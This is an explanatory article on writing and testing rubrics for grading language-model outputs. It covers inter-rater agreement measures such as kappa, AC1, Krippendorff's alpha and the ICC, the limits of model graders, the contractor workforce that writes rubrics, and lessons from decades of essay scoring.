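# Rubrics for labelling AI model outputs: how they are written, tested and used

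## What a rubric for model outputs is

A rubric is a written set of criteria for judging a piece of work, with a rule for scoring them. Teachers mark essays with rubrics. AI developers now apply them to the output of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some use the scores to compare models on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test requests. Others use the scores to train models to produce answers that score well.

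Both uses require a definite label, meaning one recorded judgment for each output, but the qualities developers care about are rarely that clear-cut. Suppose a developer asks two careful people whether a chatbot's medical answer is "appropriately cautious". One is thinking of a patient who stays at home with a serious injury, and the other of a patient who spends a night in an emergency department unnecessarily. They may well disagree, but the developer still has to record one label for the benchmark.

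Real instructions do contain phrases this vague. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported on leaked guides that OpenAI gives to the contractors who review ChatGPT's replies. According to one guide, an excellent response has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The contractors read a real user's message, summarise what they believe the user wants, and then rate and critique several replies. Two raters can therefore disagree before they even consider warmth, because they understood the request differently.

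The word "rubric" came to AI from education, where its definition varies a little. *A review of rubric use in higher education* (Reddy and Andrade, 2010) lists three essential features: criteria, descriptions of what good and poor work looks like on each criterion, and a strategy for scoring. Most rubrics mix requirements that a marker can more or less count with requirements that need judgement. In the paper's sample rubric, for an annotated bibliography in an undergraduate psychology course, full marks for references require complete details for five relevant journal papers, while full marks for the research topic require a "clear, focussed description".

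### An invented example

The following case is invented and is not medical guidance. A user writes that their elderly father has fallen and seems confused, and asks whether to wait until morning. A developer wrote four criteria for this one request. A rater decides whether an answer meets each criterion and adds up the points. Blood thinners are on the list because they make bleeding inside the skull more likely after a blow to the head.

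| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises urgent assessment | +5 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Names confusion after a fall as a warning sign | +3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Asks about blood thinners | +2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Says or implies that waiting is safe | −4 | no | no | no | yes |
| Total | | 10 | 5 | 5 | −1 |

Answer A does everything the developer hoped for. Answer B is a single sentence telling the user to take the father to an emergency department tonight. Answer C explains that confusion after a fall can be serious and asks about blood thinners, but never tells the user what to do. Answer D gives the same warning, then suggests seeing the family doctor in the morning if the father is comfortable.

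*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines a rubric for a prompt x as a set of criteria, R(x) = {c₁, c₂, …, c_K}. Here K is 4. If each criterion has a weight w, and y is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not, the total is w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + w_K y_K. Developers often rescale the total to compare prompts with different numbers of points. Dividing by the highest possible total, 10, gives the four answers scores of 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.1.

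### From a value to a score

Turning a value such as "appropriately cautious" into a score such as 0.5 takes several decisions. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), a position paper, separates these decisions using a scheme from political science. The scheme starts with a broad concept that has many meanings, here the value that a developer wants the model to show. Someone narrows this concept to an explicit definition of what to measure, called the construct. The instruments are based on the construct and include criteria, instructions for raters and a rule for combining labels. Applying the instruments to model outputs produces the labels and the score.

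**Value to construct.** Narrowing a value means dropping some of its meanings. Caution in medical advice might mean never missing an emergency, not sending people to hospital needlessly, or admitting what one cannot know from a text message. The rubric above is almost entirely about missed emergencies. That choice was implicit in the criteria rather than openly decided, which seems to be common. In a 2024 version of their paper, Wallach and colleagues observed that machine-learning researchers appear to go straight from the broad concept to the measurement instrument. An outsider can then find out what "cautious" meant only by working backwards from the scoring sheet. An emergency nurse or a family carer might have useful views on the definition but not want to read scoring sheets, which is one reason Wallach and colleagues want the definition written down first.

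**Construct to criteria.** A sound definition can still lead to a poor list of criteria. The main example in their paper is text that demeans social groups. They define it through patterns readers can spot and count, such as likening a group to animals or a disease, then imagine a colleague pointing out that these patterns don't cover common slurs. The fall rubric has similar gaps. For example, it gives no credit for telling the user when to call an ambulance.

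A rubric's wording can also cause problems. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) lists nine ways rubrics fail, including subjective language and ungrounded verification. "Responds with due urgency" would be an example of subjective language. "States the true risk of a brain bleed" looks like ungrounded verification, because it gives the rater no figure to check against.

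Criteria can also overlap. An answer that recommends waiting usually misses the 5 points for urgent assessment and loses another 4 for calling the wait safe, so one piece of bad advice lowers the score by 9 points on a 10-point rubric. The developer may want that penalty but should choose it deliberately, and the overlap is easy to miss in a list of separate items.

**From criteria to labels.** A fifth answer might say, "Get him seen tonight if you can; otherwise keep an eye on him and go first thing." Most raters would give it the 5 points for urgent assessment, but they could disagree about whether it also implies that waiting is safe. If it does, the total drops to 1. Annotation guidelines, the full instructions that surround a rubric, are meant to settle such questions. Wallach and colleagues want them at least to describe the concept and define each thing to look for, with examples,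 counterexamples and notes on context. They would then train the raters and run pilot studies to find ambiguities.

The choice of raters also matters. For demeaning text, the options include sociolinguists, who know the linguistic patterns, members of the groups concerned, who know the experience, and crowdworkers, who cost least but may need the most training. If a model's advice after a fall is to "keep an eye on him", a physician and a worried relative could interpret it quite differently.

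Adding up the labels' points gives answers B and C 5 each. The arithmetic is right, but the tie is hard to defend because B would probably get the father to hospital, while C would leave the user better informed but just as unsure as before. Answer D raises a smaller problem, since the scoring rule has to specify whether a negative total stands or counts as zero.

A larger problem appears when a developer averages scores over many prompts. A model that replied "go to an emergency department tonight" to every health question would earn at least half the points on the fall rubric. If all the test prompts described emergencies, that model would look fairly cautious. To learn whether it is *appropriately* cautious, the developer also needs prompts for which waiting until morning is good advice, and improving the fall rubric cannot replace them. Wallach and colleagues treat this as a matter of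 population and sampling, because the meaning of a score depends on which outputs went into it.

The steps need not run in one direction. Cost, or a criterion that nobody can apply, often sends people back to change the definition.

### The main kinds

In holistic scoring, a rater gives one overall judgment of the whole output. In analytic scoring, the rater judges several criteria separately and usually combines them into a total. The television writer behind *I Work in Hollywood* scored holistically, reading a conversation between a user and a chatbot, consulting a "bible" on how the chatbot ought to respond, grading the reply from 1 to 5 and typing a justification. The fall rubric is analytic. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) regard holistic scoring as a precursor of rubrics for language models, because they think a proper rubric breaks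 quality into independent parts that a rater can check one by one. Educators, however, have usually counted both kinds of scoring guide as rubrics.

For each criterion, a rater can either grade how much of a quality is present, often from 1 to 5 on a Likert scale, or answer yes or no to whether something is there. Chen and colleagues call rubrics made of yes/no items "atomic". These rubrics suit requirements that a rater can verify one at a time, such as facts and explicit instructions. A yes/no label captures nearly all of the information in an item like "Asks about blood thinners", but it misses differences of degree in a quality like warmth, where a reply can be slightly too warm. A rater can also skip scores and pick the better of two answers, which is called pairwise comparison.

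Rubrics also differ in how widely they apply. OpenAI's sentence about warmth is a general rubric that applies to any reply to any user. The fall rubric is prompt-specific and would be useless for a question about tax. A general rubric is easy to reuse, but the rater has to work out what warmth or caution requires in each case. Whoever writes a prompt-specific rubric works that out in advance, but someone has to do it again for the next prompt. *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe's overview of rubrics in reinforcement learning (training a model by reward), gives HealthBench as an example. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each medical conversation in the benchmark, with weighted criteria that a grader marks as pass or fail.

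Either a person or a language model can grade with any of these rubrics, and HealthBench uses a model. A model grader receives the rubric as part of its instructions. Wolfe describes two ways of getting a total from a model. A developer can have it label each criterion in turn and calculate the sum separately, as in the table above. Or the developer can give it the criteria and weights together and ask for one final number. The second method brings back a good deal of holistic judgment, because nobody can see exactly how the model combined the parts. Model graders also have biases, such as favouring longer answers.

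A few rubrics apply to a model's intermediate reasoning instead of its final answer. The reason, according to Chen and colleagues, is that a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, which a grader who sees only the answer will miss.

### Reliability and validity

Agreement between raters is evidence of reliability, which is how consistent the labels are when someone repeats the judgment. Validity is how far the labels reflect the construct, the quality the rubric is meant to measure, and even perfect agreement does not establish it. Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), in *The black box of AI assessment*, illustrate the difference with a ten-word spelling test. The test is reliable because different markers would all arrive at the same score, but it is a poor measure of a pupil's writing because spelling is only a small part of writing.

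### Who writes them

Professionals now do much of the rubric writing as paid piecework. Dzieza (2026) traces the demand to a problem with training in *You Could Be Next*, an investigation for *The Verge* and *New York Magazine*. Models improved quickly at programming because a computer can check whether code runs. No such check exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have collectively paid billions of dollars for professionals to write down what a good one looks like.

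Dzieza interviewed more than 30 of these workers and found that they do different parts of the work. Some write rubrics, some grade the rubrics, some use them to grade chatbot answers, and some write the ideal answer that a rubric describes. On one project, hundreds of people each invented a request, wrote the ideal response and then wrote a detailed checklist for it. Each task took several hours. Sometimes the client wants rubrics only for requests that its model still fails, so the worker must first find such a request.

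The best-known employer is Mercor, a San Francisco company that supplies training data and has had both OpenAI and Anthropic as clients. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) lists Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing alongside it as recruiters of bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors. In an advertisement for a *Rubrics Writer / Auditor*, Mercor sought people from design, writing and creative production, and gave its usual rate for creative work as $60 to $80 an hour. One duty was to flag output that is "technically competent and would not ship", which a crude checklist would let through.

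Other rates vary widely. Fortune (2026) found Mercor listings from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts, and the company said its average was $86. In August, Kelley put Mercor's payments at more than $4 million a day to 30,000 contractors in The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), which is a little over $130 each. If the $86 average still held, that would pay for about an hour and a half of work a day, which fits workers' accounts of scarce and irregular tasks. Fowler, a screenwriter whose essay Longreads (2026) excerpted, was hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026.

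These conditions probably affect the rubrics. Dzieza describes professionals who received contradictory instructions from inexperienced managers. One asked for guidance and got back a picture of a corgi captioned "Use your judgment", although guidelines exist largely so that raters don't each have to rely on their own judgment.

Language models write rubrics too. In one project that Wolfe describes, researchers gave OpenAI models a reference answer for each of about 40,000 prompts in medicine and science and had them draft 7 to 20 criteria per prompt. Paying people to write the rubrics would have cost $2.4 million, at an hour each and Mercor's lower creative rate. Work by human experts can also involve language models. A retail expert told Dzieza that her employer had cut the target time for a task from eight hours to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software and asked ChatGPT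 and Copilot to help her devise a request that they could not answer. Data companies forbid this because they sell verified human expertise.

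## How agreement between raters is measured

To find out how consistently people apply a rubric, a developer gives the same outputs to two or more raters and compares their labels. The raters have to work separately. In their survey *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), Artstein and Poesio point out that raters who discuss hard cases, or settle them by majority vote, produce labels that are useless for measuring agreement. A developer can still resolve disagreements afterwards, but has to calculate agreement from the raters' original labels.

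### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement is the percentage of outputs that both raters gave the same label. It works for any kind of label and is easy to understand, but it also counts agreement that happens by luck. Two people who label a yes/no criterion by tossing coins will agree on about half the outputs. Two people who guess at random but both say "met" most of the time will agree on more than half.

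Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for luck. It suits two raters and labels that have no order, such as yes/no labels or topics. If Aₒ is the observed agreement, written as a proportion, and Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Chance agreement, Aₑ, is how often the raters would agree if each said "met" as often as they actually do, but independently of the other. For a yes/no criterion, if the two raters say "met" for proportions p₁ and p₂ of the outputs, Aₑ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

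Suppose two raters apply one criterion from the fall rubric, "Advises urgent assessment", to 100 answers from a good model and then to 100 from a weaker one.

| | Good model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say "met" | 85 | 44 |
| Both say "not met" | 3 | 44 |
| Only the first says "met" | 6 | 6 |
| Only the second says "met" | 6 | 6 |
| Percent agreement | 88% | 88% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 83.6% | 50% |
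| Kappa | 0.27 | 0.76 |

The raters disagree about 12 of the 100 answers each time, yet kappa falls from 0.76 to 0.27. With the good model, each rater says "met" 91 times out of 100, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.91 × 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.09, or about 0.836. The raters' actual agreement is 0.88, which is 0.044 above chance. The most they could have gained over chance is 0.164, and kappa is 0.044 divided by 0.164, or about 0.27.

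The counts of the rare label help explain the low kappa. The first rater found 9 answers that failed to advise urgent assessment, and the second agreed on only 3 of them. Artstein and Poesio show that when one label is rare, kappa is roughly this fraction (here a third) minus a small correction. In effect, it measures whether the raters can find the same failures. They think the low value is justified because two raters who marked nearly every answer "met" without reading it would also agree most of the time.

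Rare labels also make kappa imprecise, because it then depends on only a few answers. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about zero to just under 0.6 for the good model, and about 0.63 to 0.89 for the weaker one.

### The dispute over rare labels

Skewed labels are common in work on AI, and researchers interpret the resulting low kappas in opposite ways. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two people checked samples of a system's output and judged the great majority correct. Kappa was as low as 0.000 where one of them gave every item the same label. The paper treats this as a flaw in kappa and relies on other measures, which were high. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three language models labelled answers and nearly always chose "false" for one category. Percent agreement was high, but kappa was low. This paper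 concludes that the high agreement came from the imbalance, and that the models did not agree on which answers should get the rare label.

The second reading seems better supported. If one rater gives every output the same label, the formula for kappa gives zero, however the other rater labels them. The first rater's labels are then no evidence that they would recognise a failure. The labels may still be mostly correct, as Artstein and Poesio acknowledge, and that is enough for some purposes.

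*Move Fast and Mend Things* addresses this problem with AC1, a coefficient devised by the statistician Kilem Gwet. It has the same form as kappa but replaces Aₑ with 2π(1 − π), where π is the average proportion of "met" labels from the two raters. Gwet reasons that raters are sure about some items and guess about others, so a correction for luck should cover only the guesses. He takes an even split between labels as a sign of guessing, which makes the correction small when labels are skewed. For the good model, the correction term is 2 × 0.91 × 0.09, or about 0.164, so AC1 is (0.88 − 0.164) / (1 − 0.164), or about 0.86. For the weaker model, AC1 is 0.76, the same as kappa.

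Supporters of AC1 like that it stays close to percent agreement. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (2013), which Gwet co-wrote, reports on pairs of raters diagnosing personality disorders. For schizoid personality disorder, every pair agreed on at least 88% of cases, but the lowest kappa was 0.565. The same pair's AC1 was 0.757. The paper argues that clinicians would expect such high agreement to mean high reliability.

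In *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, Vach and Gerke (2023) object that 2π(1 − π) is the probability that two unconnected raters will *disagree*. As labels become more lopsided, agreement by luck gets more likely, but AC1 deducts less for it. In their extreme example, two raters each reject 10% of the items and never reject the same one. The raters agree on 80% of the items, the lowest figure possible with those rates, and kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76. In the fall example, two raters who said "met" 91% of the time without reading the answers would be expected to reach an AC1 of about 0.80, close to the 0.86 of the raters who did read them.

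No coefficient can make up for having only a few failures in the sample. A developer can publish the four counts so that readers can calculate any measure they prefer, and can add more outputs that are likely to fail. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percent agreement alongside the chance-corrected measures because skewed labels are common in safety evaluations.

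### Scores on a scale

On a five-point Likert scale, plain kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as just as bad a disagreement as a 1 against a 5. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced a version that gives partial credit for near misses. The most common form, quadratic weighted kappa, suits two raters and ordered scores:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Oᵢⱼ is the proportion of outputs that got score i from the first rater and j from the second. Eᵢⱼ is the proportion expected by chance, which is the proportion of outputs the first rater scored i multiplied by the proportion the second rater scored j. The weights grow with the square of the gap between scores, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap, and a four-point gap sixteen times as much.

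The choice of weights can greatly change the measured agreement. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared a model grader with the combined labels of five experts on a five-level score. The grader's score matched the experts' on only 66.7% of 135 examples, but all but two of the mismatches were by one level, and quadratic weighted kappa was 0.84. Ross and LeGrand (2017), in *Assessing Writing Constructs*, found a similar pattern in scores for 1,315 student writing portfolios. More than 90% of paired scores were identical or adjacent, but fewer than 70% were identical, and unweighted kappa was very low. They suggest that rare labels may explain the low kappa. Another likely reason is that unweighted kappa counts adjacent scores as full disagreements.

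Krippendorff's alpha, which comes from content analysis (the systematic coding of texts by trained readers), can be used in more situations. It is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the average disagreement between raters on the same output and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the labels were shuffled among all the outputs. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two labels, so alpha works for categories, ordered scores and numbers. It also allows any number of raters and missing labels, which is useful when each rater sees only part of the data. The rare-label effect still applies to alpha, which is 0.27 and 0.76 in the fall example, like kappa.

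Alpha and kappa estimate chance agreement slightly differently. Kappa uses each rater's own rate of saying "met", so when one rater is lenient and the other harsh, its estimate of chance agreement is lower, which partly offsets their disagreement in the score. Alpha pools all raters' labels to get a single rate. Artstein and Poesio prefer pooling when the aim is to learn how well the guidelines would work with other raters, though they find the difference is usually small.

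The intraclass correlation, or ICC, suits numerical scores. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the outputs rather than from differences between raters or from noise. There are several versions, so researchers need to say which one they used. Suppose one rater gives three answers 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 3, 4 and 5. The raters never agree exactly, but they put the answers in the same order with the same gaps, so an ICC for consistency is 1, as is the ordinary correlation, Pearson's r. An ICC for absolute agreement is 0.67 because it counts the one-point difference between the raters as error. Consistency may be enough for ranking models if the same raters score all of them, but a developer needs absolute agreement if a model has to reach a fixed mark.

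Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) published several of these measures for one set of human ratings in *M-GATE*, a test of how well language models handle 30 languages. They had models translate English sentences into another language and back, and scored from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning survived. Three professional linguists, each with more than ten years' experience, then independently scored 300 of the results.

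Pairs of linguists gave the same score 51% of the time and came within one point 79% of the time. If they had chosen among the five scores at random, they would have matched 20% of the time and come within one point 52% of the time. Alpha was 0.69. The linguists differed by at least two points in 21% of comparisons. For example, one might have thought the meaning was fully preserved, which is a 5, while another thought a substantive part of it was lost, which is a 3.

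The choice of sample also affected these figures. Most translations in normal use score near the top of the scale, so Burkert and colleagues drew equal numbers from four score ranges. Their three model graders scored both this balanced sample and the full set. Agreement within one point was higher on the full set (95%, compared with 92% on the balanced sample), but alpha was lower (0.77, compared with 0.82), an example of the rare-label effect.

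### Averaging several raters

Developers often average the scores of several raters, which reduces the effect of any one person's quirks. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates how much this helps. If r is the reliability of one rater, usually estimated by the average correlation between pairs, the reliability of the mean of k raters is

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The average correlation between the three M-GATE linguists' ratings was 0.71, so the mean of their ratings has a reliability of about 0.88. Reaching 0.95 would take eight such linguists. Even raters who agree poorly can produce a fairly stable average if there are enough of them. For example, the mean of nine raters with an average correlation of 0.3 has a reliability of 0.79.

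A very high published figure may describe the reliability of a panel's average rating rather than one person's ratings. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.996. The average correlation between two raters was 0.967, which is already exceptionally high, and the Spearman-Brown formula converts that to 0.996 for the mean of nine raters. A developer who plans to use one rater per output should look at 0.967.

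Averaging can also make a model grader seem closer to human raters than it is. Burkert and colleagues report that the mean of their three model graders correlated with the mean of the three linguists at 0.78, and observe that this is at least as high as the 0.71 between individual linguists. But this compares a correlation between averages with one between individuals. A single model grader and a single linguist correlated at only about 0.65, and averaging three of each would alone raise that to about 0.77. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts a correlation of 0.88 between the mean of these linguists and the mean of three others like them, which is a fairer comparison for the 0.78, so the model graders are useful but not yet interchangeable with a second panel of linguists.

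### How much agreement is enough

Many papers describe kappa values in words, usually with the scale from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). Landis and Koch called values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They described these divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing a single example, in which two neurologists classified patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis.

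Content analysts have generally been stricter, according to Artstein and Poesio, wanting at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions from values between 0.67 and 0.8. Klaus Krippendorff, who created alpha, later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". The linguists' 0.69, which one convention calls "substantial", would allow only tentative conclusions in content analysis. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI models, reports a kappa of 0.71 between its model grader and human raters and labels it "substantial", although the grader and the humans disagreed on 13% of the labels.

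The bands also don't adjust for how common each label is. In the fall example, the two raters' agreement would be "fair" on the good model's answers and "substantial" on the weaker model's, even though they disagreed 12 times on each. If the developer switched to AC1 and kept the same bands, the "fair" result would become "almost perfect". Vach and Gerke reject that practice because Landis and Koch wrote their scale for kappa.

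How much agreement is enough depends on what the labels are for. Random disagreement about single answers matters little to a benchmark that averages thousands of them, but it matters a lot if each label decides whether a dangerous answer reaches a user. For training, the pattern of disagreement can matter more than the amount. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which models learned successfully from very noisy labels when the disagreements followed no pattern, but even highly reproducible labels caused problems when they did.

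### Shared bias and the human ceiling

All these measures compare raters with each other, so none of them can detect a mistake that everyone makes. Suppose the guidelines for the fall rubric wrongly gave "keep an eye on him" as an example of urgent advice. Raters who had studied the guidelines would agree more than raters who had not, so kappa would rise, but the labels would be worse. Adding raters would not help, because even the average of nine raters would contain the shared error in full. The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that raters' errors are independent, so it counts a shared error as part of what the raters are measuring.

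The same thing can happen with model graders, which may have learned from similar data. The three graders in M-GATE correlated with each other at about 0.83 but with individual linguists at about 0.65, so the graders shared some tendencies that the linguists did not. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five model graders with three people on questions about culture. For ratings of how well an answer did its task, the average correlation between a model and a person was 88% of the correlation between two people. On two rubrics that were more subjective, it was 58% and 66%. Agreement among model graders is therefore weak evidence that they agree with people, especially where the criteria are subjective.

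Researchers often treat agreement between people as the most they can expect from a model grader. *EUDAIMONIA* reports a kappa of 0.76 between pairs of humans and 0.71 between the grader and humans, and concludes that the grader agreed with people about as consistently as people agreed with each other. This is a sensible minimum test, because no grader can match two competent people when they disagree.

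Agreement between two people is too low to serve as a ceiling, though, because both sets of labels contain noise. If two raters correlate at r, a grader that captured exactly what they have in common, with no noise of its own, would correlate with either one at about the square root of r. For the M-GATE linguists, that is 0.84, compared with 0.71 between two linguists. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found an average kappa of 0.801 between people over 1,994 items, and a few of the 54 models it tested scored higher, up to 0.813. Such a model might be more consistent than a person or better at reproducing the raters' shared biases, and kappa cannot distinguish the two.

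An average can also hide where a grader goes wrong. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each item, and all five agreed on about a quarter of them. Model graders did better on items where people agreed more. Yet even on the unanimous items, a grader's agreement with people was 0.93 for yes/no labels and only 0.63 on a Likert scale, and human disagreement can't explain the errors on those items. On the other items, people may disagree because they value different things, as essay readers did in a 1961 study, so a grader that sides with the majority isn't necessarily right.

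*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) adds the model to the pool of human raters and recalculates alpha, without using a ceiling, to see whether the mixed group agrees as well as the people did alone. This tests whether the model could replace one of the raters, but a model that shared their bias would easily pass. To detect the bias, a developer needs evidence from outside the pool, such as whether the patients described in the prompts turned out to need hospital care.

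## What essay scoring learned about rubrics

Schools and testing companies scored open-ended writing for decades before anyone rated chatbot outputs. They faced much the same problem, because an essay has no single correct version and competent readers can disagree about how good it is.

### Fifty-three readers

The best-known demonstration comes from Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation that runs the GRE and TOEFL exams. For *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton had 53 distinguished readers sort 300 papers by first-year college students into nine piles, from worst to best. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. They received no criteria, because the aim was to see how people grade without them.

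Of the 300 papers, 94% received at least seven of the nine possible grades, and none received fewer than five different grades. This spread partly reflects the size of the panel, since a few eccentric readers out of 53 can scatter a paper's grades across the scale. The correlations between pairs of readers are more informative. Their median was 0.31, so one reader's grades would predict only about a tenth of the variation in another's. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average grade from two such readers would have a reliability of 0.47, and it would take about 20 readers to reach 0.90.

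More than half of the variation in grades was either random or peculiar to one reader. Much of the rest came from a shared sense of which papers were generally better. To explain what remained, Diederich and colleagues used factor analysis, here a search for groups of readers whose grades resembled each other's more than everyone else's. They found five such groups and called them "schools of thought". *Review Essay* (Haswell, 2014) lists the factors as ideas, mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation), organisation, wording and "flavor", roughly the personal quality of the writing. The schools did not simply follow the readers' professions, since readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another.

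The general agreement among readers is more certain than the exact number of schools they fall into. *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers* (Torgerson and Green, 1950) had already analysed the grades that 20 readers gave to 38 essays. It also found considerable general agreement, but its three smaller groups were weak enough to be due to chance.

If the schools of readers are real, averaging their scores won't settle their differences. Twenty readers who cared mostly about mechanics would produce a stable average, and so would twenty who cared mostly about ideas, but the two panels would rank the papers differently. A mixed panel's average depends on which readers the organisers happened to recruit. Similarly, when a developer averages contractors' ratings of "helpfulness", the result depends on which contractors did the rating.

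Diederich later built a scoring scale with eight criteria, each scored on five points, which researchers used for more than two decades. Haswell says Diederich meant it as a "common vocabulary" to help teachers resolve their differences, not as a way to give a paper a single score. Several writing scholars, at one time including Haswell, have accused the 1961 study of reducing good writing to a few standard traits. That seems a little unfair to the study, which was designed to expose disagreement, although its authors hoped it would be a step towards closer agreement.

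### How testing bodies raised agreement

No testing organisation can afford 20 readers per essay, so they tried to make readers score more alike, first by giving them a shared scale. But a scale alone leaves a lot to each reader's judgement. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) includes a five-level holistic rubric on which a 4 is "generally well-developed" and "somewhat conveys meaning", while a 3 is obviously flawed but competent. Two readers could easily disagree about whether the same essay is a 3 or a 4.

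Sample papers, which testers call exemplars, show scorers where one score ends and the next begins. Several experts score a real response and agree on its mark, and trainees then study it alongside the rubric. ETS advises test developers to collect exemplars for every score level and for the different ways of earning each score. For example, spoken responses in many different accents can earn a 4. The set should also include unusual responses, such as off-topic answers, so that scorers know how to handle them or when to pass them to someone more experienced.

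After training, a reader takes a qualifying test by scoring responses for which experts have already agreed the marks. A reader who fails can often try again, but the organisation may retrain or dismiss anyone who fails twice. Some programmes repeat the test before every scoring session because readers' standards can shift over time.

Monitoring continues during scoring. Supervisors mix pre-scored responses in with the real ones and check whether readers give them the agreed marks. They also rescore some of each reader's work. In one ETS example with experienced readers, about every 20th response was a hidden check, and each supervisor monitored 12 readers. In another, where scoring was infrequent, every tenth response was a check and each supervisor monitored six readers.

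Many programmes also use double marking, in which two people score the same essay separately. If their marks are far apart, a third reader typically decides the final mark. The Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education (2021) requires double marking for high school English essays, and its contractor hires only people with a degree related to the subject to mark them.

Double marking gives testers a continuous record of agreement between readers, but the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* points out that agreement statistics cannot establish how inaccurate the scoring is. If every reader slowly becomes more lenient, the hidden checks can reveal it because they compare readers with a fixed mark.

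These procedures raise agreement partly by teaching readers and partly by selecting them. A reader from the "flavor" school who can't get used to a rubric about organisation will fail the qualifying test and leave. High agreement among the remaining readers is therefore good evidence that they can apply the experts' standard, but weak evidence that other educated people would share it. Diederich's lawyers and executives probably wouldn't have shared it.

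Graders can agree without a list of criteria. Thompson, in *Criteria for Grading Student Writing Quality*, notes that English teachers can agree consistently when they sort papers quickly by general impression. But nobody knew which qualities had decided the sorting, and a testing body that has to justify its marks needs to know that.

### What the reviews found

*The use of scoring rubrics* (Jonsson and Svingby, 2007) reviewed 75 studies and concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if they are analytic, topic-specific, and accompanied by exemplars or rater training. It did not find that using a rubric is enough to make judgments valid. *HEQCO’s Guide to Developing Valid and Reliable Rubrics* (McKeown and Lenarcic Biss, 2018), written for the Higher Education Quality Council of Ontario, recommends basing a new rubric on existing tools to increase its validity, and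 suggests consulting experts.

Reddy and Andrade's 2010 review of rubrics in higher education also found that rubrics can lead markers to interpret students' work in relatively similar ways. But the evidence was weaker than readers might expect from the number of studies, because most did not describe how their rubrics were developed. Some mentioned pilots and reliability tests, but very few reported the results.

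The advice to score analytically has some experimental support. *Analytic or holistic* (Jönsson, Balan and Hartell, 2021) compared two groups of teachers. One group graded a student's work piece by piece over a semester and then gave an overall grade, while the other received all the work at once. Teachers in the first group agreed with each other more, particularly in English as a foreign language, but those in the second group referred to the criteria more often when they justified their grades. The sample was small and the teachers were volunteers. "Analytic" here also meant grading separate assignments, not separate qualities of a single essay, so the result supports analytic rubrics only indirectly.

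A rubric can also fail to direct a reader's attention. *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity* (Humphry and Heldsinger, 2014) describes an experiment by Rezaei and Lovorn in which people graded a piece of writing both with and without a rubric. Even with the rubric, the mechanics of the writing influenced them more than its content did. Teachers may not notice this. Jeong (2015) cites research in which rubrics made teachers more confident in their ratings, though confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

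### The halo effect

Analytic scoring is useful only if raters judge the criteria separately. In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike reported that ratings of employees' intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability all correlated highly, and to about the same degree. Raters apparently formed a general opinion of each man and let it influence every judgment, a common failure that Thorndike called the halo effect.

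Humphry and Heldsinger found what looked like a severe halo effect in a statewide writing test in Western Australia. About 200 trained raters scored stories by about 87,000 schoolchildren a year on nine criteria, including spelling, vocabulary, subject matter and an overall "on-balance" judgment. Seven of the criteria used the same scale, from 0 to 7, while punctuation went up to 6 and spelling to 5.

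The total scores had three peaks, at or near 9, 18 and 27. Children's results in reading and mathematics had no such peaks, and the peaks did not match the averages of the year groups. The peaks appeared because raters tended to give a child the same score on every criterion. A child who scores 1, 2 or 3 on all nine criteria has a total of 9, 18 or 27. About 55% of children had the same score on at least seven of the nine criteria. In effect, the test sorted children into three broad groups. At one large high school, about 40% of the students fell within a range of just five points.

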